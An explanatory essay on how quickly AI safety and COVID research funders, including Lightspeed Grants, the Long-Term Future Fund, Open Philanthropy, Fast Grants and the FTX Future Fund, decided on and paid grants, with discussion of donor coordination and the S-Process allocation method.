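# Lightspeed Grants and fast-turnaround funding rounds for AI safety

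## Why AI safety applicants waited months for an answer in 2023

Lightspeed Grants was a grant round for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, mainly by reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Lightcone Infrastructure, the Californian non-profit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, ran it in the summer of 2023. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became a large donor to AI safety work. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, thought grantmakers could treat applicants better, and offered a reply within about 60 days, or within 14 for people who needed one urgently.

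Sixty days was a fast turnaround for AI safety funding in 2023, because researchers had only a few funders to choose from and those funders were having a bad year.

### Who had money to give

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It mostly sought out its grantees. By its own account, its grantmaking process usually starts with an hour-long phone call rather than a standard form.

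The Long-Term Future Fund took requests from anyone. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where donations do the most good. EA Funds invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) counted about 250 grants in 2022, worth about $10 million in total. The fund used rolling applications, so people could apply at any time and it decided each case separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, instead held grant rounds, in which all applications share a deadline and the funder decides them together. Habryka had spent more than five years making grants for the two funds.

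### From the form to the bank account

Suppose a researcher asks the Long-Term Future Fund for a year's salary. People from that fund also run the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* lists the steps. One fund manager, the principal investigator, weighs the application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, writes an assessment and gives a score between -5 and +5. Other managers read the file and add their own scores. If the average clears a threshold, which the fund expected to set between 2.5 and 3, reviewers with other expertise check the grant, mainly for compliance with charity law. Almost all approved applications pass this check. The researcher then learns of the approval, signs the paperwork and waits for the transfer.

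The steps in reviewing an application don't need to take months. At a sister fund, managers had five days to vote by default, and usually only about two of them voted. The delay builds up between steps, while applications wait for someone to pick them up. Asya Bergal (2023) described these delays in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which she wrote as the fund's outgoing chair. The managers generally had three to ten hours a week for the fund, on top of other jobs, and no formal manager held them to deadlines. She thought rolling applications made the delays worse because each application had its own deadline to track, while a round would have given everyone one busy period to plan around. Bergal herself assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on most decisions, so applications also waited for her.

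Open Philanthropy had full-time staff and more steps. Its investigation typically took one to three months and two to ten hours of the applicant's time. A small or urgent grant, or one to a familiar organisation, could take a week or less, and a complicated one could take six to nine months or longer. Senior staff then gave or refused "conditional approval", usually within a week or two. Open Philanthropy generally does not pay grants itself, so its recommendation then went to an outside foundation, which did the legal checks and gave formal approval, normally in around a month. The typical times add up to a little over two months at the quick end and about four and a half at the slow end, most of it investigation. The current version of the process, described in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, still allows one to three months for the investigation and now puts the applicant's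 share of the work at around 20 hours.

In 2023 the final stage, from the start of formal approval to payment, took a median of 23 days for grants to individuals, 25 for American non-profits, 47 for grantees abroad and 52 for universities. One of Open Philanthropy's teams warned applicants that the grants staff generally could not process even an urgent payment in under five business days. A person or project without charitable status may also need to find a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the grant and passes it on.

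The Survival and Flourishing Fund's response times are harder to determine, and the figures here come from only one applicant. That applicant, who received $90,000, reported waiting about five months for a decision in a year when the fund was changing its procedures, and two to three months in earlier years.

### Three measures of speed

A funder's speed can be measured in at least three ways. Decision time is the time from submitting an application to getting a yes or no. Payment time is the time from a yes to money in the grantee's account. Lateness is the number of days between the date the funder gave for an answer and the date the answer arrives. For example, if a researcher applies on 1 March, is told to expect an answer by 1 April, gets a yes on 1 May and receives the money on 1 June, decision time is 61 days, payment time is 31 days and lateness is 30 days. A funder can do well on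 one measure and badly on another, because voting faster doesn't shorten a legal review that holds up payment.

Applicants' bad feeling probably came more from getting answers later than they expected than from the length of the wait itself. Traditional funders often take many months over grants of similar size, but academics can plan for this because they are used to starting a project the year after they win the money. One applicant to EA Funds wrote that a few months had not seemed unreasonable, and that the problem was being led by the application form to expect a much quicker decision.

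These measures depend on what counts as a yes. Open Philanthropy could not legally guarantee a grant before its outside partner had approved it, but over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants it had formally recommended went through, so in practice the applicant had an answer at conditional approval. At other funders, the gap between a recommendation and a final grant can matter more. When EA Funds stopped processing grants for June and July 2025, people whose grants it had recommended by 1 June had until 10 June to complete the legal checks if they wanted their money before August.

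Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days for the fund's whole history. The different periods mean the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap that wide is what one would expect if most people heard within weeks and a few waited a very long time. Averages over recent applications can also make a funder look faster than it is. If one counts only decisions on applications from the last 30 days, no wait longer than 30 days can appear.

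### The money that disappeared

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been a fourth large funder until November 2022. It opened that February and, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion. Then FTX collapsed, and the fund's team resigned on 10 November, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many it had already committed to.

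Open Philanthropy responded by pausing most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which concern humanity's long-run future and include AI risk. It had to decide how far to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar it would fund. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, sorted them into tiers and asked what each cut-off would cost per year. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking in that period, by dollars, would have cleared the new bar outright. About 70% would have cleared a looser bar that applied only under certain conditions, such as the grant not taking long to investigate. Karnofsky's point estimate was 55%.

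Applicants FTX would have funded were now applying to the remaining funders, whose own wealth had fallen with the stock market. Open Philanthropy had not cut its budget, and Karnofsky expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise.

The Long-Term Future Fund also raised its bar, to a level that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would not have met. Bergal thought the collapse had slowed the fund because more people applied, each decision was harder and mattered more with less money available elsewhere, and at least one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath. By the summer of 2023 the fund was short of money and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar. More staff time would not have got these applicants paid, because the fund first had to find donors.

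Public interest in AI risk rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after an open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Habryka expected many newcomers to want to donate to the field, though they had no obvious way to choose among projects.

### Donor chicken

Even a project that several donors like can go unfunded for months. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) explains why with two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill the same charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she does better to keep her money for something else, and the same goes for Bob. Both therefore have a reason to wait and no reason to be open about their plans. Habryka calls this standoff “donor chicken.”

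To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a project needs $100,000 and two donors, Alice and Bob, have $100,000 each. Both value the project at 10. Each also has a second choice that they value at 6 if it gets the full $100,000 and that the other donor values at 0.

| | Bob funds the project | Bob funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the project | Alice 10, Bob 10 | Alice 10, Bob 16 |
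| Alice funds her second choice | Alice 16, Bob 10 | Alice 6, Bob 6 |

Alice would like Bob to pay, since she then gets 16. If she were sure he wouldn't, she would pay herself and get 10 instead of 6. So they both wait to find out what the other will do. If both guess wrong, they end up in the bottom right-hand corner. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* also describes this outcome, in which each donor gives to a second favourite, assuming the other will fund the shared favourite, which then gets nothing. GiveWell's remedy is to split the gap. If each gives $50,000 to the project and the rest to a second choice, and half the money does half the good, both get 13.

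GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had just faced a real case. A donor told it in confidence that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of about $6.3 million. If it had counted the promised million towards that total, it would have steered other donors elsewhere and SCI would have ended with $6.3 million. SCI would have ended with $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, so being candid would have cost the charity $1 million. GiveWell set the target halfway, at $6.8 million, and admitted that it was improvising.

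Foundations outside effective altruism also wait for one another. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* criticizes funders who refuse to be the first to back a project and treat another foundation's commitment as a seal of approval. Alice waits because she hopes to save her money, but these foundations are afraid of looking foolish, and splitting the cost would not remove that fear. Applicants can't tell which motive is behind the wait, because they see only that nobody has said yes.

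The delay affects donors very little. An organisation with a year of reserves can keep paying salaries through a three-month wait and start the project late, but a person with two months' savings has to find other work and may no longer be free when the money comes. The wait is also long compared with the projects such people usually seek funding for, since three months is a quarter of a one-year project and the full length of a three-month one.

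A case from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund, shows how delays can hurt an applicant, although it did not involve AI safety. In October 2023 a psychotherapist applied for money to treat clients who could not afford to pay, and gave 24 November as a hard deadline. Since a therapist can't drop clients at short notice, the applicant stopped taking new ones in advance. At the end of January, about two months after the deadline, the fund wrote that it was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. The applicant read this as a yes and turned away all new clients. In March the fund still had not decided. The manager apologised for the poor communication but maintained that he had given aims, not promises, and that the fund had to show a public benefit before it could legally pay for mental health care. Other people fairly pointed out that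 an expression of interest is not a commitment, though an organisation with reserves could have made the same mistake and lost much less.

### Habryka's complaints

When Habryka announced Lightspeed in June 2023, he wrote that existing grantmakers' application forms were needlessly complicated and that an answer could take months, often with no word in between. Donor chicken, in which each funder holds off in the hope that another will pay, delayed decisions further. He argued that the uncertainty distorted organisations' plans and was especially harmful to small experiments, because someone with an idea might wait months to try it and, if the trial went well, wait again for the money to continue.

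He was recruiting applicants and donors for a rival scheme, so his criticisms call for some caution. But Bergal did not dispute the complaint about slowness, despite having a strong incentive to. The complaint about forms is weaker, at least against EA Funds. A manager there had earlier told applicants that the form should take under two hours and that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on it.

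His other complaints were on behalf of donors. A wealthy person who wanted to reduce AI risk could look for projects among friends, start a foundation, or give the money to a fund like the Long-Term Future Fund and learn fairly little about where it went, because the fund was publishing fewer explanations of its grants. Bergal's account also supports this. She had stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were already overwhelmed with applications.

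## Fast Grants for COVID research, and the Future Fund open call that followed it

Three years before Habryka complained about AI safety funders, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen had similar complaints about science funding. Collison runs the payments company Stripe, and Cowen is an economist at George Mason University. In March 2020, as the first lockdowns began, they learned that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on COVID. According to Fortune (2023), the plan to fund such people quickly came out of a five-minute phone call. Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley, became the third founder, and they opened Fast Grants about ten days after having the idea.

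Most of the figures on Fast Grants come from a retrospective that its founders published in June 2021 with a16z, a venture capital firm. The founders had reason to view the programme favourably, though they were fairly open about its limits.

### How Fast Grants decided in days

The Fast Grants application took scientists less than 30 minutes to fill in. The founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and send the money a few days later. Grants ran from $10,000 to $500,000. According to the call circulated at the University of California, San Francisco, winners would be paid as quickly as their universities could receive the money.

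Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* lists three strict eligibility conditions: applicants had to be principal investigators (scientists who run their own lab or research programme) at an academic institution, had to be working already on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months, and had to need more money to finish it. Scientists outside the United States could also apply. The conditions probably saved the reviewers a lot of work. A university had already hired each applicant and could receive a grant on their behalf, so reviewers had less need to ask whether a stranger could run a project or whether anyone could legally pay them.

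About 20 people reviewed the applications, most of them early in their careers and from top universities and labs. *QUICK GRANTS FOR SCIENTISTS*, an article from the programme's first weeks, describes them as volunteers. At least three of them read each application that won money, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful application, in three phases.

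A funder that doesn't require reviewers to agree rejects fewer good projects but funds more bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers independently likes a good project 60% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If all three must like a project, only 22% of good projects get through, and almost no bad ones. If two must like it, 65% of good projects and 3% of bad ones get through. If one is enough, 94% of good projects and 27% of bad ones do. A funder who accepts a single reviewer's enthusiasm has to expect some embarrassing grants. The founders expected them, and wrote that they were "much more worried about missing out on supporting important work than looking silly."

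Winners had few obligations afterwards. They had to post their results as free preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) and send a one-paragraph update each month. They could change their plans freely as long as they still spent the money on COVID research.

The founders had expected a few hundred applications at most, but they received 4,000 serious ones in the first week and more than 6,000 over the life of the programme. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each. They funded about one application in 23.

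The reviewers each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours in total. That is an average of four to eight minutes for each of the 6,000 applications. Funded applications were read at least three times, so many of the rejected ones must have received less time than that average. The founders doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They may be right, but they reported no check on this, such as having a second panel score a sample of the applications.

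The programme was also cheap to run. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that Cowen chaired, handled the money and took less than 3% for overhead, or at most $1.5 million on $50 million. After the initial work, four part-time staff each spent a few hours a week on it. But the 3% leaves out some costs. The reviewers volunteered their time, and Mercatus already had a system for paying grants quickly because it hosted Emergent Ventures, a fast-grants programme Cowen had started in 2018. A new organisation copying Fast Grants would have to build such a system first.

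### Where the money came from

The founders were surprised by how many donors would back an untested scheme. Several individuals gave a million dollars or more without speaking to them. Few organisations contributed, and the founders thought this was because the project looked a bit weird, which seemed to bother individuals less. This fits the complaint that foundations are afraid to go first.

The donors also pooled their money, so a lab did not need two of them to agree on its project. Donor chicken therefore could not hold up any single grant, though it could still have kept the pool small. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, Fast Grants committed about $21 million to 127 projects in its first round, then stopped taking applications while Cowen looked for money for a second. Some promising projects in the first round went unfunded for lack of money.

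### Whether applicants really heard in 48 hours

The founders wrote that the first grants went out within 48 hours, and the programme's website claimed that more than 130 grants were made that quickly. The few dates available suggest that some people waited longer. Eight days after announcing the programme, Cowen reported in *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020), on his blog Marginal Revolution, that 40 awards worth about $7 million had gone out the day before. The programme had already rejected nearly 4,000 applicants.

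*A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) gives a full set of dates for one grant. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician at the University of Toronto who wanted to study COVID in children and their families, reportedly applied on 6 April, was approved on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. The decision therefore took ten days and the payment another four. The programme's website puts the launch on 7 April, a day after his reported application, so one of these dates may be slightly off, but a one-day error would not explain the difference between two days and ten. Perhaps the founders counted from when the reviewers took up a batch of applications, or perhaps Maguire's application needed a second review.

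Two weeks from application to payment was still very fast. The founders put the usual wait for an NIH decision at 200 to 600 days. When Cowen and his colleagues informally asked applicants about their other funding, many expected to wait six months for the money, or four with luck. The thousands of applicants whom Fast Grants turned down knew within about a week and could try elsewhere.

Fast Grants did not keep the 48-hour target for long. Its later rounds took up to two weeks, and on its web page Emergent Ventures eventually promised decisions in under 14 days. According to the Fast Grants website, many of the obvious projects were by then under way and the science had moved on, so it had become worth reading proposals more closely. Reviewers of later applications also often needed to look at earlier results. In April 2020, many good labs had work in progress but no money, and almost any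 sensible reviewer could spot them. Once the programme had funded many of those labs, the choices got harder. The founders said they would not recommend a 48-hour turnaround in all circumstances.

### What the grants changed

The strongest evidence for the programme is a survey of its grantees, in which 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened without it.

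The second figure is hard to take at face value. The founders surveyed only people who had received money, and only 81 of more than 260 seem to have answered. Recipients were likely to be generous, because they were grateful and some might want another grant. The answer also seems inconsistent with the eligibility rules, which required every applicant to be working on the project already. Many of the 64% may have meant that their project would have stalled, or that they would have dropped part of it. The founders conceded that most of these scientists might well have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that the programme had sped up some quite important work by perhaps six months.

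A better test would check whether the applicants who just missed out mostly gave up or did the work anyway a few months later. This would show whether Fast Grants funded research that would not otherwise exist or mainly made research happen sooner. The reviewers' scores would identify these applicants, but the founders published no such comparison.

Other funding does seem to have been slow to arrive. Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that the university's researchers had sent the NIH many COVID proposals and that none had yet won a grant. A large share of Fast Grants awards went to the top 20 institutions, although the founders had expected scientists at famous universities to find funds easily and had hoped to help people elsewhere. Many of the winners at those top institutions had little or no other funding when they applied.

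SalivaDirect is the founders' favourite success. A team at Yale showed that a COVID test could work as well on saliva as on a swab from deep in the nose. Swabs and the people trained to use them were scarce in 2020, so a test that needed neither could reach many more people. The National Basketball Association used it at the closed site near Orlando where it finished its 2020 season. Yale has an endowment of over $30 billion, yet its School of Public Health did not fund the team in time, and Fast Grants did. The project suited a quick grant because the lab was already working on a question it could answer within months and mainly lacked money. Because the founders singled it out from more than 260 grants, it is weak evidence of how the typical one turned out.

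The drug trials went worse. American regulators have approved about 1,800 drugs, and one of them might have worked against COVID. Labs can screen many of these drugs on cells in a dish, then test the most promising in patients. The risk is fairly low because doctors already know how people react to them. Fast Grants funded a number of these trials in the United States, but very few took place. The founders mainly blamed institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people, and other university offices that kept to their normal pace. Recruiting patients and running the trials were also slow and expensive. More than a year into the pandemic, the country had completed trials of only ten drugs for COVID.

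How much a fast funder helps in such a case depends on whether the team can seek funding and ethical approval at the same time. Suppose a trial needs 180 days to get funding and 120 days to get ethical approval. If the two run side by side, the trial can start on day 180. Cutting the funding decision to two days moves the start to day 120, only 60 days sooner, because the team still has to wait for the ethics board. If the board won't look at a proposal until it has funding, the same cut moves the start from day 300 to day 122, which saves the full 178 days. Faster funding can't move the start before day 120 in either case.

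Some trials did start quickly. The Audacious Project, a donor, reported on its *Fast Grants* page that Bert Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins started an outpatient trial of alpha-blockers, a type of blood pressure drug, within two months of getting his grant. The largest Fast Grant went to a trial that recruited patients in Brazil. Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada co-led it, and by early 2022 it had tested 11 treatments. It found that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. Mills told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial, and that getting the money quickly had helped the team start work in Brazil. Drug trials could therefore avoid the delays seen at American universities, though one trial abroad is weak evidence of how common such delays were elsewhere.

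The Canadian grants also show that fast funding can lead to support from slower funders. Maguire's study later won support from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the national funder, as did John Bell, a cancer scientist in Ottawa whose team wanted to turn its cancer-fighting viruses into a COVID vaccine. Bell could not spend his cancer grants on the idea, but Fast Grants paid for the early data that got him a major grant. His vaccine produced a strong immune response in mice and monkeys, but he did not publish that result until December 2021, when much of the world had been using other vaccines for a year.

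The founders acknowledged that Fast Grants had not changed the timeline for vaccines, and that vaccines mattered more than anything else they could have funded. The successful vaccines depended on decades of basic research, much of it funded by the NIH, which the founders were criticising. They also accepted that many of their grants led to no useful discovery, and thought this normal for a funder that takes risks.

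By January 2022 Fast Grants had not opened a new call for some time, though it was still funding some work, including on a vaccine against all coronaviruses. Cowen told Borthwick that several governments and quite a few foundations wanted to apply its lessons. Mills doubted that large institutions could, because he thought the model depended on individuals who wanted to disrupt the system. Collison and Hsu went on to help start the Arc Institute in California, which gives scientists eight years of unrestricted funding at a time. It draws on the Fast Grants experience by letting scientists change their plans, which slow funders can also do.

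### The Future Fund's open call

The Future Fund tried something similar when it opened on 28 February 2022, with a call for applications that closed three weeks later, on 21 March. The fund said it would ask only for the information it needed. It set no upper limit on requests, and companies could apply as well as charities. One rejected applicant later wrote that Fast Grants had inspired the call. AI was one of many areas the fund was interested in, along with pandemics, economic growth and the governance of space. AI projects received 15 of the call's 69 grants and about $5 million.

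The fund's promise on speed was more qualified than many applicants remembered. Beckstead, its chief executive, later quoted the website as saying "We aim to arrive at decisions on most proposals within 14 days". Complex cases might take longer, but the team would probably approve a request for under $1 million within a week if it understood and liked the proposal and there were no serious risks.

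The open call received more than 1,700 applications. In its June 2022 update, the Future Fund reported funding 69 of them, or 4%, nearly the same share as Fast Grants. It gave the total as $26 million in one place and $27 million in another, so the average grant was close to $400,000, about twice the size of a Fast Grant.

The Future Fund put applications through more checks than Fast Grants, where one enthusiastic reviewer could carry a proposal. Beckstead (2022) explained in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund’s approach to grantmaking* that two people reviewed each application to the open call, and that two or more outside experts also reviewed most of those it funded. A typical grant needed a recommendation, a screening for legal and reputational risks and for harm to other funders' work, a second staff member's support, and an independent final sign-off.

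That caution made sense given whom the fund had invited. Fast Grants accepted only heads of labs with work in progress, while the Future Fund wanted people to start new organisations and let anyone ask for any amount, which for some was hundreds of millions of dollars. Its reviewers had to judge the person, the idea and the possible harm all at once, often for applicants with no university backing.

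A commenter on Beckstead's post pointed to another difference. Fast Grants was adding a little money to a system in which the NIH alone gives out more than $40 billion a year, so a careless rejection did limited damage. The Future Fund was becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, and many of the applicants it rejected had no comparable funder to turn to. The commenter concluded that it needed to put much more into its process and communication, though he did not want it to slow down.

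### Where the reviewers' time went

The first reviewer gave each application a score out of ten. About 20% scored six or more, and the fund financed 18% of those, or roughly 60 of 340. It made fewer than ten grants from the other 1,360 or so applications, so the team could have rejected everything below six after one reading and lost only those few grants.

The hard part was choosing among the 340 applications, since the fund also rejected more than four in five of those. It reported that it quickly accepted or rejected the obvious cases and spent much of its time debating borderline ones. The process took about twice as long as the team had hoped. The fund attributed the strain to the volume of applications, the time it and its advisers spent on borderline cases, and its own statement that it would aim for 14 days.

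The fund decided a large majority of applications within about two weeks and sent nearly everyone else an update. About 12%, or some 200 applications, took longer, some considerably longer. These tended to be complex, expensive, in unfamiliar fields, or submitted close to the deadline. In May, Beckstead wrote that 99% of applicants had received a decision.

### The complaints

Some people waiting past the 14 days felt misled. One wrote that the missed date had forced applicants to change their plans, and that the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or the difficulty of the task. Beckstead answered that the fund had promised to decide on "most" proposals in that time and had done so, though he allowed that it could perhaps have communicated more carefully. He was right about the wording, since 88% of decisions were on time, but applicants couldn't tell from that promise whether their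 own would be. Applicants also couldn't easily tell when the 14 days began. Some counted from the deadline, which added two or three weeks to the wait for anyone who had applied in the first week.

The complaint that drew the longest argument was that the fund gave almost no feedback. One applicant submitted two proposals, received one rejection, and could not tell which proposal it referred to. A commenter who worked with project leaders said that supporters of some organisations wanted to know what a rejection from the richest new funder meant, and the leaders could not tell them.

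Beckstead defended the policy by saying that writing useful comments on more than 1,600 rejected applications would have significantly reduced what else the team could do that year. He also thought that, with so many letters, a badly worded one was likely to end up on Twitter or bring a threat of legal action. He didn't want to hire somebody for the job, because the first few hires shape an organisation and the existing team would have had to supervise the work closely. Another commenter agreed with him, arguing that anybody able to write good feedback would do more good by assessing further applications.

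A former employee of TripleByte, a company that interviewed programmers, offered the best reply to this. TripleByte had given every candidate feedback by having interviewers tick boxes that inserted ready-made paragraphs into an email. Each email took about 30 seconds, and the fear of lawsuits had proved much exaggerated. At that rate, the Future Fund's rejections would have taken about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Ticked boxes are a poor substitute for real advice, and applicants might learn to write for them, but they would still have told people whether their idea was outside the fund's interests or had come close. Beckstead's argument holds for tailored comments but is weak against this quicker kind of feedback. He said he might try something similar for people who had nearly won a grant.

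Other frustrations had less to do with the fund's judgement. In public comments, staff at several American universities asked for the fund's legal name, address or proof of charitable status, which their offices needed to process applications. A short form saves scientists time but doesn't reduce their universities' paperwork. Applicants also wanted to see who had won, and the fund published a list with its June update.

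All these complaints come from a few dozen people who chose to post on a forum, out of more than 1,600 rejected applicants, so they don't show how common such feelings were. Some rejected applicants liked the process. The applicant who had mentioned Fast Grants called the low red tape and quick answers "awesome" and worried mainly that the work would wear out the reviewers.

### What the fund concluded

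The Future Fund judged that its open call went somewhat worse than expected but was still a reasonable use of time and money. It thought its other ways of finding grants produced more than twice as much value per hour of work as the call did. It was most disappointed that the call brought in few new founders. Most of the interesting proposals came from people already working in the fund's areas or already part of effective altruism.

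One reader doubted that the call had been a fair test of this, since three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the field to develop a serious plan. Another, who already followed effective altruism and FTX's founder, heard of the fund only in April, after the deadline. If they are right, the problem was the short application window, and the fund could have left the call open for three months and still made decisions in two weeks. A third reader suggested comparing the projects just above and just below the cut-off a few years later, which would have shown what the money had changed and which Fast Grants has not done either.

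The fund considered changing how it would run a future open call. It would spend less time on borderline cases, ask applicants for more concrete plans and details of their other funding, and have outsiders do more of the reviewing. It had no plans to run another call in the next few months, and FTX collapsed that November before it could do so. The fund also granted $2 million to Lightcone outside the open call, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later brought a claim over that grant.

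## What Lightspeed Grants promised and how it divided the money

Seven months after FTX collapsed, Lightspeed gave its applicants a firmer date than the Future Fund had. On 7 June, Habryka announced in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) that the round had $5 million to give away and would take applications until 6 July. People could ask for anything from $5,000 to the full $5 million. All applicants would hear back around the start of August. Anyone who needed an answer sooner could ask for a venture grant, which one person could approve alone, and would hear within 14 days of applying.

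Habryka also described the wait as 30 to 60 days. Answers were due in early August, so someone who applied on the first day would wait about 60 days and someone who applied on the last day about 30. Applying early did not bring an earlier answer, except through the 14-day option, but every applicant had a date to plan around.

One commenter asked why anybody should believe it, since effective altruist organisations often missed their deadlines. Habryka called this a fair criticism, but said he was "quite confident" about early August because the date was built into the evaluation process. He also expected to answer urgent requests within 14 days, but warned that he might have to reject a lot of people to do it. The main decisions came somewhat later than he had promised.

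Habryka eventually wanted most applicants to hear back within two weeks, but he set easier targets for the first round while the team gained experience. The team cared about speed because, in its experience, waiting for money often caused projects to fail, according to a copy of Lightspeed's website in *Exploratory Grants in AI Safety*, a listing on the grant-search site Granted AI. One of Habryka's colleagues thought a name like "Lightspeed" should be reserved for funders who pay within about 24 hours, and suggested "Quite Fast Grants" instead.

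### Who could apply

Lightspeed looked for projects that might substantially change humanity's future. Habryka named four areas where he thought such projects were most likely: reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, preventing the development or spread of new pathogens, improving the reasoning of important decision-makers, and finding neglected considerations that could change how people think about the future. He also welcomed ideas outside these areas and expected to fund several.

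He also listed seven grants by the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as examples of what he wanted. Five concerned AI safety, including $23,544 for 12 episodes of a research podcast, $82,000 for a year of Robert Miles's videos on AI risk, and $524,000 for FAR, a research organisation. The other two went to the forecasting site Manifold Markets and to a group developing a COVID vaccine that people could give themselves. The largest of the seven was about a tenth of the maximum Lightspeed request.

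Individuals could apply as well as charities, and Habryka said the round could pay for a PhD or someone's salary, as long as the person's work benefited the public clearly enough to satisfy the American tax authorities. Lightspeed offered people without a charity fiscal sponsorship through Hack Club Bank, the financial service of a non-profit that supports teenage programmers. Hack Club took a fee. The website copy names EA Funds as the sponsor instead, but it is marked as a draft, so the announcement is more reliable. When an applicant asked about Russia, where many banks can't receive transfers from abroad, Habryka said paying people there would be quite hard.

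The application form was supposed to take one to two hours. Habryka thought applicants often spent far longer than they needed to because they were nervous, or put off applying altogether. He therefore held two-hour video calls every Thursday until the deadline, where people could fill in the form together and ask questions. He reminded applicants about the last call, held on closing day, in *Final Lightspeed Grants coworking office hours*. Applicants could also edit a submitted form until the evaluation period ended, so they had less reason to polish it before submitting.

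The form asked for a rough budget and told individuals to include their self-employment taxes. One commenter pointed out that working out the tax on a grant could take much longer than the estimated two hours. Habryka agreed that it sometimes would, but advised people to apply anyway. Another commenter thanked him for the form's similarity to the Long-Term Future Fund's. Anyone who had already applied there could reuse much of their text, which probably saved more time than a shorter form with new questions would have.

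### What donors could see before they paid

Lightcone, which did not own the $5 million, recommended grants, and Tallinn and any other donors who joined decided what to pay. Habryka invited donors to read the applications, rely on Lightspeed's evaluators or bring their own, and fund projects directly. After reading the evaluations, a donor could give more or less than planned, or withdraw.

Habryka later explained the appeal of this arrangement to Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, in a conversation published as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. A rich person who starts a foundation has to find someone they trust with a large part of their fortune before seeing any grants. Under Habryka's method, the donor waits until the evaluators finish, then moves a slider from zero to one, two or three million dollars to see which grants each extra million would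 pay for. Donors can keep their money if they don't like the results.

The same freedom made the round less certain for applicants, because the donors could cut the planned $5 million budget after hundreds of people had applied and the evaluators had done their work.

### How the software divided the money

Lightspeed used a version of the S-Process, which Habryka had developed with Tallinn and Andrew Critch, who helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The "S" stands for "simulation", according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Evaluators enter their opinions of the projects, and before anyone pays, the software shows where the money would go.

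Lightspeed had about five evaluators. Lightcone and the donors chose them for their general reasoning ability and because they knew many of the likely applicants or their referees. For each project, an evaluator draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes down, because a project's first $50,000 might pay its lead researcher and the next $50,000 a less essential assistant. Together, an evaluator's curves show the order in which that person would spend any sum. The software never compares one evaluator's numbers with another's, so an evaluator who rates everything highly gains no extra influence.

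Each donor then decides how much money each evaluator should direct. With the curves and budgets in place, the software works as follows:

1. It spends each evaluator's budget as that person would if nobody else were giving.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, it keeps one dollar and refunds the rest in equal shares. If four evaluators each give a project $1,000, the project keeps $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back.
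3. It spends each refund on whatever that evaluator would fund next, still ignoring the others.
4. It repeats the refunds and the spending until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each. Both think project A is the best use of money but can't use more than $60,000, so each gives it that much. The first puts the remaining $40,000 into project B, and the second puts it into project C. A now has $120,000, twice what either evaluator wanted it to have. The software therefore refunds $30,000 to each evaluator, and they add it to B and C. A ends up with $60,000, and B and C with $70,000 each.

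One refund was enough here because neither evaluator wanted to give A any more. If each evaluator instead wanted to split any further money equally between A and their own second choice, each refund would create a new overlap in A, which would lead to another, smaller refund.

| Cycle | Each evaluator spends | Of which on A | Of which on B or C | Each gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
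| 2 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| 3 | $7,500 | $3,750 | $3,750 | $1,875 |
| 4 | $1,875 | about $938 | about $938 | about $469 |

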